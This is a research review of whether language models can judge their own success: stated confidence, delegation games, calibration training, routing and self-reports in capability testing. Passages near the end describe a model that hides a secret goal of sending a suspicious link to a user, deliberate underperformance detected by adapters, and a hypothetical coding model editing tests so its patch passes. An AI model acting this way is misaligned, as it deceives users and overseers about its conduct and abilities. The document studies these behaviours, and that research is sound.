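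For most models, ratings of effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. Using each model's best rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average, depending on task difficulty and the type of model. This overstates the gain somewhat, because the best of seven ratings, picked after seeing the results, can never do worse than confidence. But effort was the best rating too often for this selection to explain the whole gain, especially on reasoning tasks. For recalling facts, confidence and ability were more useful, which makes sense because a wrong fact can come to mind as easily as a right one.

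Effort ratings seem to reflect more than the wording of the task. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings still predicted errors after the researchers controlled for response length. One possible reason is that post-training rewards a confident tone but has less effect on how models rate effort. The study didn't test this, since it included no earlier versions of the models.

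The researchers also report that effort is better calibrated than confidence. This is harder to interpret because an effort of 2 out of 10 isn't an estimate of the chance of success, while a confidence of 8 out of 10 can reasonably be read as 80%.

Models gave all these ratings after answering, so the ratings couldn't help them decide whether to start. In a further test, models considered one or more of the ratings first and could then decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of the difficult questions right when it had to answer them all. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 35.2% right after considering its confidence, 39.4% after considering effort, and 41.5% after considering confidence, effort and ability together. GPT-5.2 mini did about as well after considering effort as after considering confidence. Gemini 3 Flash hardly improved with any of the ratings. Its ratings contained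 useful information, but like GPT-5.5 on the impossible tasks, it didn't always act on what it reported.

Nobody has yet tried the effort question on long coding jobs, where it would be easy to add to a forecast.

### Forecasts by newer models

Few studies have published success forecasts by models released since mid-2026. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the gaps between forecast and actual success measured on earlier models may no longer apply.

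Newer agents tend to overestimate their own running time, a less flattering error than those in forecasts of success. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how long each of 222 tasks would take them. Each model's median forecast was 15 minutes, but their median running times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, respectively. If the models had a general habit of making themselves look good, their forecasts would have been too short.

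Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its forecasts for the 87 valid problems averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Selecting problems this way inflates the gap, because those that look solvable will include many whose difficulty the model has underestimated. The forecasts were still useful for choosing where to start, since the model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. Some of the nine solutions shared a method, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent successes.

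Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, come closer to ordinary programming. They asked three open models to forecast their success on command-line tasks such as repairing repositories and configuring servers. Each model then attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its true chance than a single attempt. All three were overconfident on both sets of tasks:

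| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easier set | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Forecast too high by | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Success rate, harder set | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Forecast too high by | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

On a task involving a server that checks login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), close to its forecast, but Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts. When it reviewed those attempts, however, it judged 31 of them successful.

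Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for command-line work, so this pair comes closest to a comparison across training stages. Tmax-9B is much less overconfident, but mostly because it is better at the tasks. On the easier set, the gap between its forecasts and its actual success rate is 16 points smaller, with 13 points coming from a higher success rate and 3 from lower forecasts. On the harder set, the gap is 17 points smaller, with 10 points coming from a higher success rate and 7 from lower forecasts.

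However, Qwen3.5-9B was already a finished assistant, so comparing the pair can't show how turning a base model into an assistant changes its forecasts. None of these studies compares a base model with its tuned version, so they measure the error in coding forecasts without showing that post-training caused it. Rewards for sounding sure could be responsible, but a base model might also have learned optimism from programmers who write that their fix should work.

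## Confidence shown in choices instead of words

In the experiment with paid coding contracts, each model wrote down a numerical forecast just before it accepted or declined, so it may have based its choice on that number. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) asked for no forecast and looked only at what models chose to do, because models learn from a large share of human writing, including many accounts of doubt and self-examination. A model can therefore produce a convincing "I'm not sure about this one" by imitating such text, whatever its chance of being right.

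Animals can't describe their confidence, so psychologists study their choices instead. In one kind of test, an animal gets memory or perception tasks of varying difficulty and may opt out of a trial. If it mostly opts out when it would have failed, it is presumably responding to its own uncertainty. Other tests check whether an animal prepares for what it will need later, for example by choosing a tool or storing food. Ackerman adapted these ideas into two games for language models.

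### Answering a question or passing it on

He first gave 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 a baseline test of 447 hard science questions from GPQA and 500 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA. Each set had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

In the Delegate Game, the prompt begins with 50 earlier questions and shows which of them a simulated teammate got right. The model then sees a new question and either answers it or passes it to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.

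Suppose the teammate got 20 of the 50 right, so the teammate's chance on a new question is about 40%. The new question is when a certain update to the video game *Terraria* came out. The model should answer if it has a 70% chance of knowing the date and pass if it has a 20% chance.

One round shows little, since either choice could be luck. Passing more often to a better teammate shows only that the model has learned something about the teammate. The evidence for self-knowledge is that the model mainly passes the questions it failed in the baseline test. A model that gets 50% of questions right would score 50% by always answering. If it answered only the questions it would get right and passed the rest to a teammate with 40% accuracy, the team would score 50% + 50% × 40% = 70%, assuming the teammate is equally accurate on the questions the model fails.

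Almost no model came close to this. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

### Controlling for how hard a question looks

As with the coding contracts, a model could succeed just by recognizing which questions look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's length, share of non-letter characters, topic, and either the type of answer or a human rating of difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

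He then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related once the controls have explained what they can. With one control $z$, the formula is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ is whether the model was right in the baseline test and $y$ is whether it chose to answer in the game. If $x$ and $y$ correlate at 0.30, and each correlates at 0.40 with how easy the question looks, the partial correlation is 0.14/0.84, or 0.17. In that case, nearly half of the apparent self-knowledge came from how easy the question looked.

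Across all models and question sets, the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. Newer models did better, but few showed a significant effect on all four sets.

Whether a model got a question right earlier is a rough measure of its confidence, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its baseline answer, which is zero when all the probability is on one letter and highest when it is spread evenly. The partial correlation between this uncertainty and the choice to answer or pass reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Uncertainty therefore predicted models' choices better than it predicted whether their answers were correct.

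The models also relied heavily on surface cues, which were often misleading. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted passing on a question were associated with questions the models were good at. For example, several models passed more often on factual questions that asked for a number, although they did better than average on those.

Ackerman also asked models how confident they were that they would get each question right. These self-reports followed the surface cues more closely than the game choices did, and in most cases followed the baseline uncertainty less closely. This is the most direct evidence that a choice can draw on information that a stated confidence leaves out. The effect shrank but did not disappear when models had to choose before they could write an answer, so it doesn't depend entirely on possible answers competing with the option to pass.

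The controls, however, don't include how other models did on the same questions. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve various problems. On factual tests, the yes-or-no replies mostly followed one scale of difficulty that the models shared, and the models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. When one model said yes and another said no, their replies gave almost no information about which would do better, once the researchers accounted for overall differences in performance. Some of what looks like self-knowledge in the Delegate Game could therefore be a sense of what is hard for language models in general. Researchers could check this using Ackerman's 17 sets of baseline results.

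### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Suppose a model chose option B in the baseline test. In a new conversation, it gets the same question with its earlier answer blanked out, and a message that the answer was wrong, which may not be true. It must choose a different option. To do this reliably, it has to work out that it would have chosen B. Binder and colleagues had to train models to predict their own answers, but the models in this game get no such training and must act on the prediction.

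Models sometimes change an answer just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this with a neutral message saying that the earlier response was "lost in transmission", then calculated

$$\text{lift} = \frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that changed. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game, its lift is 0.5. A perfect score is 1, and the best models managed about half of that.

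A model could also raise its score by guessing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to its choices. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that none of these strategies could explain on either multiple-choice set. In an interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, when GPT-4o changed an answer, the new answer matched its second choice from the baseline test 73% of the time on factual questions and 44% on science questions. Picking at random among the three other options would match 33% of the time.

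The models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain, which doesn't fit the idea that they predict their answers. A person who could predict their own answer would find it easiest to avoid one they were sure of. Perhaps the instruction makes the model's first choice only slightly less likely, which is enough to change the answer when the second choice is almost as likely. The model would still be using information about its first choice, but this is a much weaker ability than predicting that choice.

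Skill at one game didn't carry over to the other. GPT-4.1 did well at the Second Chance Game but was noticeably worse than GPT-4o at the Delegate Game in the interim report. Grok 3 showed significant self-knowledge on all four sets in that report's Delegate Game, but it may have been adding noise in the Second Chance Game.

### Habits that differ between companies

A model can have a useful signal of its own uncertainty and still answer too often or too rarely. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on two question sets in two formats, and they were significantly biased toward answering instead of passing in all but one of the 16 cases. GPT-5, tested without reasoning, had the most extreme bias. He suggests that RLHF gave the models a "personality" that makes them reluctant to pass. This would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that the usual scoring rules encourage guessing.

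One of his measures of this bias is

$$t \cdot \mathrm{FP} - (1-t)\cdot \mathrm{FN}$$

where $t$ is the teammate's accuracy, FP the rate at which the model answers questions it had got wrong, and FN the rate at which it passes questions it had got right. A positive score need not mean a bad habit. A model that can't tell which questions it knows, but is better than its teammate overall, should answer everything, and that also gives a positive score. This excuse doesn't work when the teammate has a perfect record, yet some models rarely passed even then.

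Grok 3 showed the opposite habit. In one round, it passed the *Terraria* question to a teammate that had got only five of 50 questions right. Grok had given its own answer a probability of 74% in the baseline test, and it mentioned the same date again when it passed.

The differences between companies suggest that post-training causes the bias, but don't prove it. Companies also use different pretraining data, network designs and model sizes, and Ackerman had no earlier versions of the OpenAI models to compare. The four OpenAI models probably share data and methods, so the 16 cases are not independent. Models from the same company can also differ. In the interim report, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed too often and Gemini 2.5 Flash too rarely. Testing the saved versions of Olmo 3 on the Delegate Game would show whether the bias appears during post-training, and at which stage.

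Other experiments suggest that the confidence signal and the willingness to answer are partly separate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models declined to answer at rates from 27% to 82%, but confidence predicted whether they would answer in all four. When the researchers altered the models' activations to change how often they declined, about 67% of the effect came through changes in confidence and 26% through changes in how the models acted on it.

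### Choices can be distorted too

Models' choices are an imperfect measure of their ability because text can sway them. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let models reason about a question, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" into the reasoning. The models then chose whether to answer or call a tool for help. Across nine open models and two tasks, inserting doubt rather than confidence raised tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But only 42% of the changed choices suited what the model could do without help, 2 percentage points more than if the changes had fallen on random questions.

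*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that choices and stated confidence may share the same distortion. Four models without reasoning answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answers again and chose whether to give each one to a user or say "I don't know". Their numerical confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.20 in AUROC. The difference was only 0.02 for the probabilities of the answer letters.

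Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness, as long as the models declined whenever it fell too low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the letter probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. In two Gemma models, activations recorded right after the answer already reflected the later choice more than whether the answer was right. Stated confidence may therefore reflect how ready a model is to stand by an answer, and a test based on choices could measure the same readiness.

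### Information present before the answer

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence with the uncertainty in its answer probabilities, measured separately, across stages of training. The two already agreed better than chance in the base model, and the agreement improved after instruction tuning and again after further training on the task.

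Training on the Delegate Game also improved stated confidence, although the training examples contained only choices to answer or pass. Altering the relevant activations changed the confidence reports but left accuracy mostly intact. This suggests that post-training can connect an existing signal to what a model says. But the training target was the model's own uncertainty, not whether its answers were correct. Since tuning often makes answer probabilities overconfident, a model could get better at reporting its uncertainty without getting better at predicting whether it is right.

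Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a signal of correctness itself. They recorded six models' activations after each question, before the model had written any of its answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to get right, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$, and used the difference as a direction:

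$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

The further a new question's activations lie along $w$, the more likely a correct answer should be. The team found this direction using only trivia questions, then tested it on other subjects. They compared it with the models' stated confidence and with an outside predictor that learned from the same trivia results but saw only the text of each question. Averaged over the six models, the AUROC was:

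| Test questions | Stated confidence | Outside predictor | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On most subjects, the activations contained far more information about success than the models' words did. The outside predictor was slightly better on trivia but worse on most new subjects, so the activations didn't just reflect the topics of the training questions. When models wrote "I don't know", the activations were usually at the low end of the direction, which suggests that some of this information reaches their answers.

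The comparison gives the activations an advantage, because the researchers used thousands of marked answers to find the direction, while the models stated their confidence without any such training. Even so, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored higher than its activations on simple arithmetic, 0.91 to 0.84.

The networks do contain some information about success in mathematics, but the direction learned from trivia misses it and fails on GSM8K. When the team used GSM8K questions to find the direction instead, it classified about two thirds of them correctly, where guessing would apparently give half.

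A model's written reasoning can also contain information that its verdict leaves out. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on surface features of the text that models wrote while judging whether they could solve a problem. On three of six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success at least as well as the models' own yes-or-no verdicts.

The evidence that models leave useful information out of their answers is therefore strong for factual questions and weaker for problems that need several steps of reasoning. Users of commercial models usually can't read activations, so this information helps them only if developers train the model to report it.

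## Training models to judge what they can do

Developers can try to train a model to report the information its network already contains about its chances of success. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, a model sees a question and, before attempting it, must either keep it or hand it to a stronger system. Without special training, every model the team tested on mathematics, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 models, kept more questions than it answered correctly, and some kept nearly all the questions.

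The team has the model answer each question five times to find out which ones it can solve. A mathematics question counts as solvable if at least one of the five answers is right. A multiple-choice science question needs at least three right answers, because a guess can succeed. Labels for questions near the boundary depend on luck. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt gets at least one right answer in five with probability $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. So a problem can be labelled solvable even though the model usually gets it wrong, and labelling this problem twice would give different labels 44% of the time, even if the model had not changed.

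Six released models then learned their own labels: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion. In the three SFT versions, the model imitated the bare label, the label preceded by an explanation it had written itself, or the label preceded by a much larger model's explanation. Whichever model wrote the explanation had already seen the label. In the reinforcement learning version, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, gaining a point if the decision matched the label and losing one if it didn't.

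Reinforcement learning works only if the model's replies vary. The algorithm, GRPO, compares 16 replies to the same question, and if the model keeps the question all 16 times, no reply is better than the others. The team therefore began with questions on which the untrained model's replies differed. Without this step, Qwen3 8B still kept 484 of the 490 mathematics test questions after training.

### When training changes the ability

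Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 questions and learns perfectly from labels recording which ones it can solve, but the training damages its skill and it now solves only 50. It still answers "I can" to the original 60, so it scores perfectly against the old labels, but at least 10 of those answers are now wrong. More are wrong if the model can now solve some questions it used to fail. If there are five of these, it must have lost 15 of the original 60, so 15 of its "I can" answers and five of its "I can't" answers are wrong.

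The team therefore had each trained model attempt the test questions again and compared its decisions with the new results. They used macro F1, which gives equal weight to both decisions. For each decision, precision $P$ is the share of times it was right when the model made it, and recall $R$ is the share of questions calling for it on which the model made it. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

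Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. In the invented example, it drops from 1 to 0.90 if the model only loses questions, and to 0.80 if the model loses 15 questions and gains five.

Averaged over the six models, the results were as follows, where "skill kept" is accuracy after training as a share of accuracy before:

| | Mathematics: macro F1 | Mathematics: skill kept | Science: macro F1 | Science: skill kept |
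|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| SFT, label only | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| SFT, own explanation | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| SFT, larger model's explanation | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

Training on labels alone badly damaged most of the models, perhaps because they stopped writing out their working. Qwen3 4B shows why the old labels would have been misleading. As this training continued on science, the model's decisions agreed more with the old labels and less with the new ones, while its accuracy collapsed. With reinforcement learning, agreement with both sets of labels rose.

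On science, models trained with reinforcement learning judged their ability only slightly better than models trained with SFT with explanations. The main advantage of reinforcement learning was that the models kept their skill. SFT used a learning rate ten times higher, which could explain some of the skill loss, so the team also tried gentler versions of SFT on the two smallest Qwen models. One version trained a small add-on without changing the original weights. The models kept at least 99% of their skill, but their macro F1 was between 0.51 and 0.73, compared with 0.66 to 0.85 when the same models were trained with reinforcement learning.

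Average accuracy can stay the same even if a model stops solving ten questions and starts solving ten others. The team checked for this in the two smallest Qwen models, on mathematics and coding. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the labels had changed, less than the 5.4% expected from chance alone. As far as this test could detect, the models could still solve the same questions.

### Hard questions or hard kinds of question

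The mathematics test mixes 300 grade-school problems, 100 competition-style problems and 90 from AIME, a difficult American competition. A model could do well just by handing over most of the AIME problems. To measure how well this strategy alone would do, the team shuffled each model's decisions within each of the three sources, so that it handed over the same number of problems from each source, but chosen at random.

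Qwen3 4B scored 0.80 with its real decisions, 0.70 with shuffled ones and 0.51 before training. By this measure, about two thirds of its improvement came from recognizing the kind of problem and one third from telling problems of the same kind apart. In the other five models, recognizing the kind of problem accounted for roughly 64% to 84% of the improvement.

The skill carried over to new subjects unevenly. The two smallest Qwen models scored 0.78 and 0.79 on mathematics after training only on science, but Qwen3 4B scored 0.51 on science after training on mathematics, about what random decisions would score. The results for 722 Python problems were more encouraging. Before training, Qwen3 4B handed over one or two of them. After training on science questions alone, it handed over about 81. It could solve 18% of those and 74% of the ones it kept. It was still too optimistic, keeping 89% of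 the problems when it could solve only 68% of the full set in a single attempt.

To check whether the models had learned about themselves and not just about difficulty, the team measured how often OLMoE, a small model from another developer, solved the same Python problems. The Qwen models' decisions correlated with their own success at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's success rates, but with OLMoE's success at only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for their own. The decisions therefore reflect more than what is hard for OLMoE, but they could still reflect what is hard for Qwen models in general. A nearly identical model would be a better comparison, as it is in other tests of introspection.

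### Sending hard questions to a stronger model

For someone who wants to save money on a large model, any accurate prediction of failure will do. The team let the two smallest Qwen models decide which of the 490 mathematics questions to send to Qwen3 235B:

| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the small model alone | 60% | 69% |
| Accuracy with questions sent at random | 65% | 72% |
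| Accuracy with questions the small model chose to send | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the large model alone | 86% | 86% |
| Questions sent | 96 | 73 |

Qwen3 4B closed about two thirds of the gap to the large model by sending it 15% of the questions. Each decision took about 0.4 seconds.

A router can also work without special training by sampling five answers from the small model and sending the question on if they disagree. For Qwen3 4B, this did about as well as the trained decisions on mathematics (0.78 against 0.80) and better on science (0.75 against 0.64). But the small model has to write five full solutions before the router can decide, whereas a trained decision on mathematics takes about 150 tokens.

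The mathematics labels aren't ideal for routing either, because a user normally wants one answer and not the best of five. If the small model has a chance $p_L$ of being right, the large model has a chance $p_C$, and a call to the large model costs as much as a loss of $c$ in accuracy, sending the question is worthwhile only when

$$p_C - p_L > c$$

If $c$ is 0.1, a problem that the small model solves 20% of the time and the large model solves 25% of the time should stay with the small model, even though that model will probably fail. An extension of the method uses this trade-off as the reward. To route well, the small model has to predict the large model's success as well as its own, which goes beyond self-assessment.

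### Consistent judgments can be wrong

All these labels come from checking answers against a key. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to train models without one. Their models invent tasks they consider feasible or infeasible, then judge the feasibility of each task eight times. The reward is the share of the eight judgments that agree with the majority.

The method addresses inconsistency in models' judgments of what they can do. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale had four models invent technical tasks they judged feasible, then changed the terminology, the language of the instructions and the numbers while trying to keep the difficulty the same. The models reversed their judgment on 46% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 79% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) of the altered tasks. If two tasks are equally hard, a model that calls one feasible and the other infeasible must be wrong about one of them.

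But a model can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. If it judges a bug fix feasible all eight times, it gets the full reward of 1 whether or not it can fix the bug. If it gives the correct verdict five times and the wrong one three times, it gets only 0.625. The reward would therefore favour a model that is always overconfident over one that is uncertain but usually right.

The main score in Kale and Dhami's paper measures whether a model that invents a task it labels feasible or infeasible later gives the same verdict, so it is another test of consistency. Over 30 rounds of training, this score rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. The paper's headline gain of 28% is Llama's 9.4-point increase as a share of its starting score. On an outside test, Llama's F1 rose from 56.1% to 63.1% and Qwen's from 62.2% to 68.3%, but in that test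 models judge whether a question is answerable, not whether they can answer it themselves. Kale and Dhami did not test whether the trained models could do the tasks they called feasible.

The training relied on some outside judgment, since graduate students had checked the 100 example tasks it started from. The models also learned to raise their reward by inventing very simple or very complicated tasks, on which their verdicts agreed more easily. Kale and Dhami responded with filters that removed, among other things, near-duplicates and tasks that mentioned images or video.

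One task that Qwen invented as infeasible was writing code to extract social security and credit card numbers from customers' emails. A model might refuse to do this, but it may well be able to. Rewarding eight matching verdicts would reinforce this confusion between refusal and inability.

The published settings are also puzzling because they give a temperature of 0 for the judgments. At that setting a model picks its most likely word every time, so the eight verdicts should almost always agree, and it isn't clear what the reward was responding to.

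### Training agents on how their attempts end

Longer tasks provide another source of labels, because each attempt eventually succeeds or fails. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The reward used the Brier score to compare each estimate with the final outcome. The main live test used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agent performs through text commands.

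The agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts both before and after training. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of that improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have had an even lower calibration error.

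Failed attempts run longer, as the gap between 20% of attempts and 5.7% of steps shows, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. An agent could therefore appear to foresee failure by lowering its confidence as the steps go by. Hathidara tested a rule that used only the step number. Over whole attempts, it separated successes from failures at least as well as the trained agents did. Over the first three steps, however, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The trained agents scored 0.74 to 0.79 on those steps, compared with 0.69 for the untrained agent and 0.71 for a control agent that had learned only to write its confidence in the right format. Counting steps therefore can't explain the early improvement.

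The improvement came mainly from recognizing which tasks were hard. Even at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training brought no significant improvement in ALFWorld and only a small one in the first three steps in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. Such a forecast can help someone decide which tasks to give an agent, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to stop an attempt already under way.

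Post-training can therefore make models' reports of their abilities more accurate as well as less accurate. The evidence covers models of up to 14 billion parameters working on exam questions, short programs and text games. Every model had already been trained as an assistant, so the gains in accuracy don't show what had caused its errors.

### Admitting a mistake and knowing a limit

Other researchers have trained models to be honest about what they have already done. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues. In half of them, the assistant answered a school-level question wrongly and admitted it when asked, and in the rest it answered correctly and confirmed that it had.

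The team then gave the model a longer task with a goal it had to keep secret, such as getting a suspicious link to a user it was tutoring. When they asked afterwards whether it had hidden goals, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it, for an F1 of 0. The trained model nearly always admitted it (F1 of 0.98), and it claimed a hidden goal in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Further questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

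Some of this may be disobedience rather than honesty, because the model had to break an instruction to confess. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the trained model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this disobedience probably contributed to the result but was not the main cause.

In another experiment, they used hard questions to which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. Training the model to correctly call these answers false mostly removed its tendency to confess hidden goals, and training it to call them true restored much of that tendency. The method seems to work by bringing what the model reports closer to what it believes, so it can't be expected to correct a model's false belief about its abilities.

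OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related method that uses reinforcement learning. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a separate report on whether it followed each of its instructions. A reward model scores this report only for honesty. The report doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for reporting a shortcut. In one example, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with those numbers but didn't get the lengths right, and its report stated that it had missed the target.

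In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases on average. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it left unreported would be higher. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realized it had made a mistake.

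Training can also get a model to report habits it has learned to deny. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B describe behaviour that researchers have planted in them. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of 56 test models, most of which had planted habits unlike those in its training. It was less reliable at detecting models that deliberately underperform. With the add-on, two such models reported underperforming in 33.0% of their replies, but models that did not deliberately underperform also reported it in 15.8% of theirs.

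Training a model to confess what it has done doesn't teach it to estimate whether it can do a task. Suppose a coding model can't fix a bug and secretly edits the test so that its patch passes. If it was trained to confess, it may well report the edit, because it made the edit and the conversation records it. But if the patch contains an error the model overlooked, it will honestly report that the patch is correct. And if a programmer asks beforehand whether the model can fix the bug, it has nothing to confess yet, so its answer depends on how well it can estimate its chances.

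## Self-reports in risk assessment and capability testing

Before releasing a model, developers test it for abilities that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into a computer network. They can't test every ability, and some tests take weeks. Asking the model what it can do takes seconds, but whether its answer is good enough depends on how the testers plan to use it.

Evaluators might use a model's self-reports to decide which abilities to test first. This only requires the model to rank its abilities correctly, which it can do even if it rates all of them 30 points too high.

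If a model's self-report has to replace a test that would cost too much, it must give the right level of ability, or at least be wrong by a known amount. A correct ranking isn't enough. A model may correctly report that it is better at network attacks than at chemistry, but evaluators still wouldn't know whether it would succeed in 5% of attacks or in 50%.

A self-report only needs to contain a useful suggestion to help with elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. If the model suggests that it would do better with a debugger, testers can give it one and compare the scores. A bad suggestion wastes one run. But testers who have tried all of a model's suggestions may still not have seen its best performance. Gemma detected far more planted concepts after researchers weakened its tendency to refuse, and a model may never suggest a change like that.

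Self-reports must meet the highest standard when they are used as evidence in a published risk report, in which a developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders usually can't repeat the developer's tests, so they need to know not only the correct level of an ability but also how often self-reports have understated similar abilities, because that mistake makes a dangerous model look safe.

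### A screen for 100 tasks

Suppose a model can do 30 of 100 test tasks. Testers ask it to rate its chance of success on each task, and they skip every task it rates below 0.3. We can assume the same error rates as the coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, which gave ratings below 0.3 to 11% of the tasks they passed and ratings of 0.7 or above to 62% of the tasks they failed.

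At those rates, the screen misses about three of the 30 abilities (11%). The model also rates about 43 of the 70 tasks it fails (62%) at 0.7 or above, so the screen wrongly counts them as abilities.

The same rates limit how much work the screen can save. At most 38% of the 70 failures, or about 27, can have ratings below 0.3. Including the three missed abilities, the testers can skip at most 30 tasks and must still run at least 70. High ratings are also weak evidence of ability. At most 27 of the real abilities can have ratings of 0.7 or above, alongside the 43 failures, so at most 38% of the high ratings are right, compared with 30% for tasks picked at random.

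A missed ability also costs more than a wasted test. Let $c$ be the cost of a test, $L$ the cost of releasing a model with a dangerous ability that nobody noticed, and $p$ the chance that a task with a low rating is one the model can do. Skipping the test makes sense only if

$$pL < c$$

In the best case above, the model can do three of the 30 skipped tasks. That makes $p$ about 0.11, so skipping a test is worthwhile only if missing an ability is less than about nine times as bad as running the test. That may be true of a minor coding skill but hardly of an ability that could help someone shut down a hospital's computers, so the testers should run that test whatever the model's rating.

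Testers can still use the ratings to decide which tasks to test first. In the best case, the 70 highest-rated tasks include 27 of the 30 abilities, while 70 tasks chosen at random would include 21 on average, so testers with a deadline would find the abilities somewhat sooner.

The borrowed rates pool three models and several ways of asking, which hides large differences between them. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so at most one or two in 100 tasks could have been rated below 0.3. A screen based on these forecasts would skip almost no tasks and therefore miss almost nothing. The wording of the instructions also affects the ratings. Agents that gave a finished patch an ordinary review rated 72% of failures at 0.7 or above, compared with 45% when they were told to look for bugs. In the example, 50 failures would look like abilities at the first rate and 32 at the second.

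A second opinion from another model may not help. Before starting work, the three models agreed on whether a task would pass or fail in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. That is lower than each model's own success rate, so the paper presumably counts a shared prediction as right only if it held for all three. When the models looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those shared verdicts were right.

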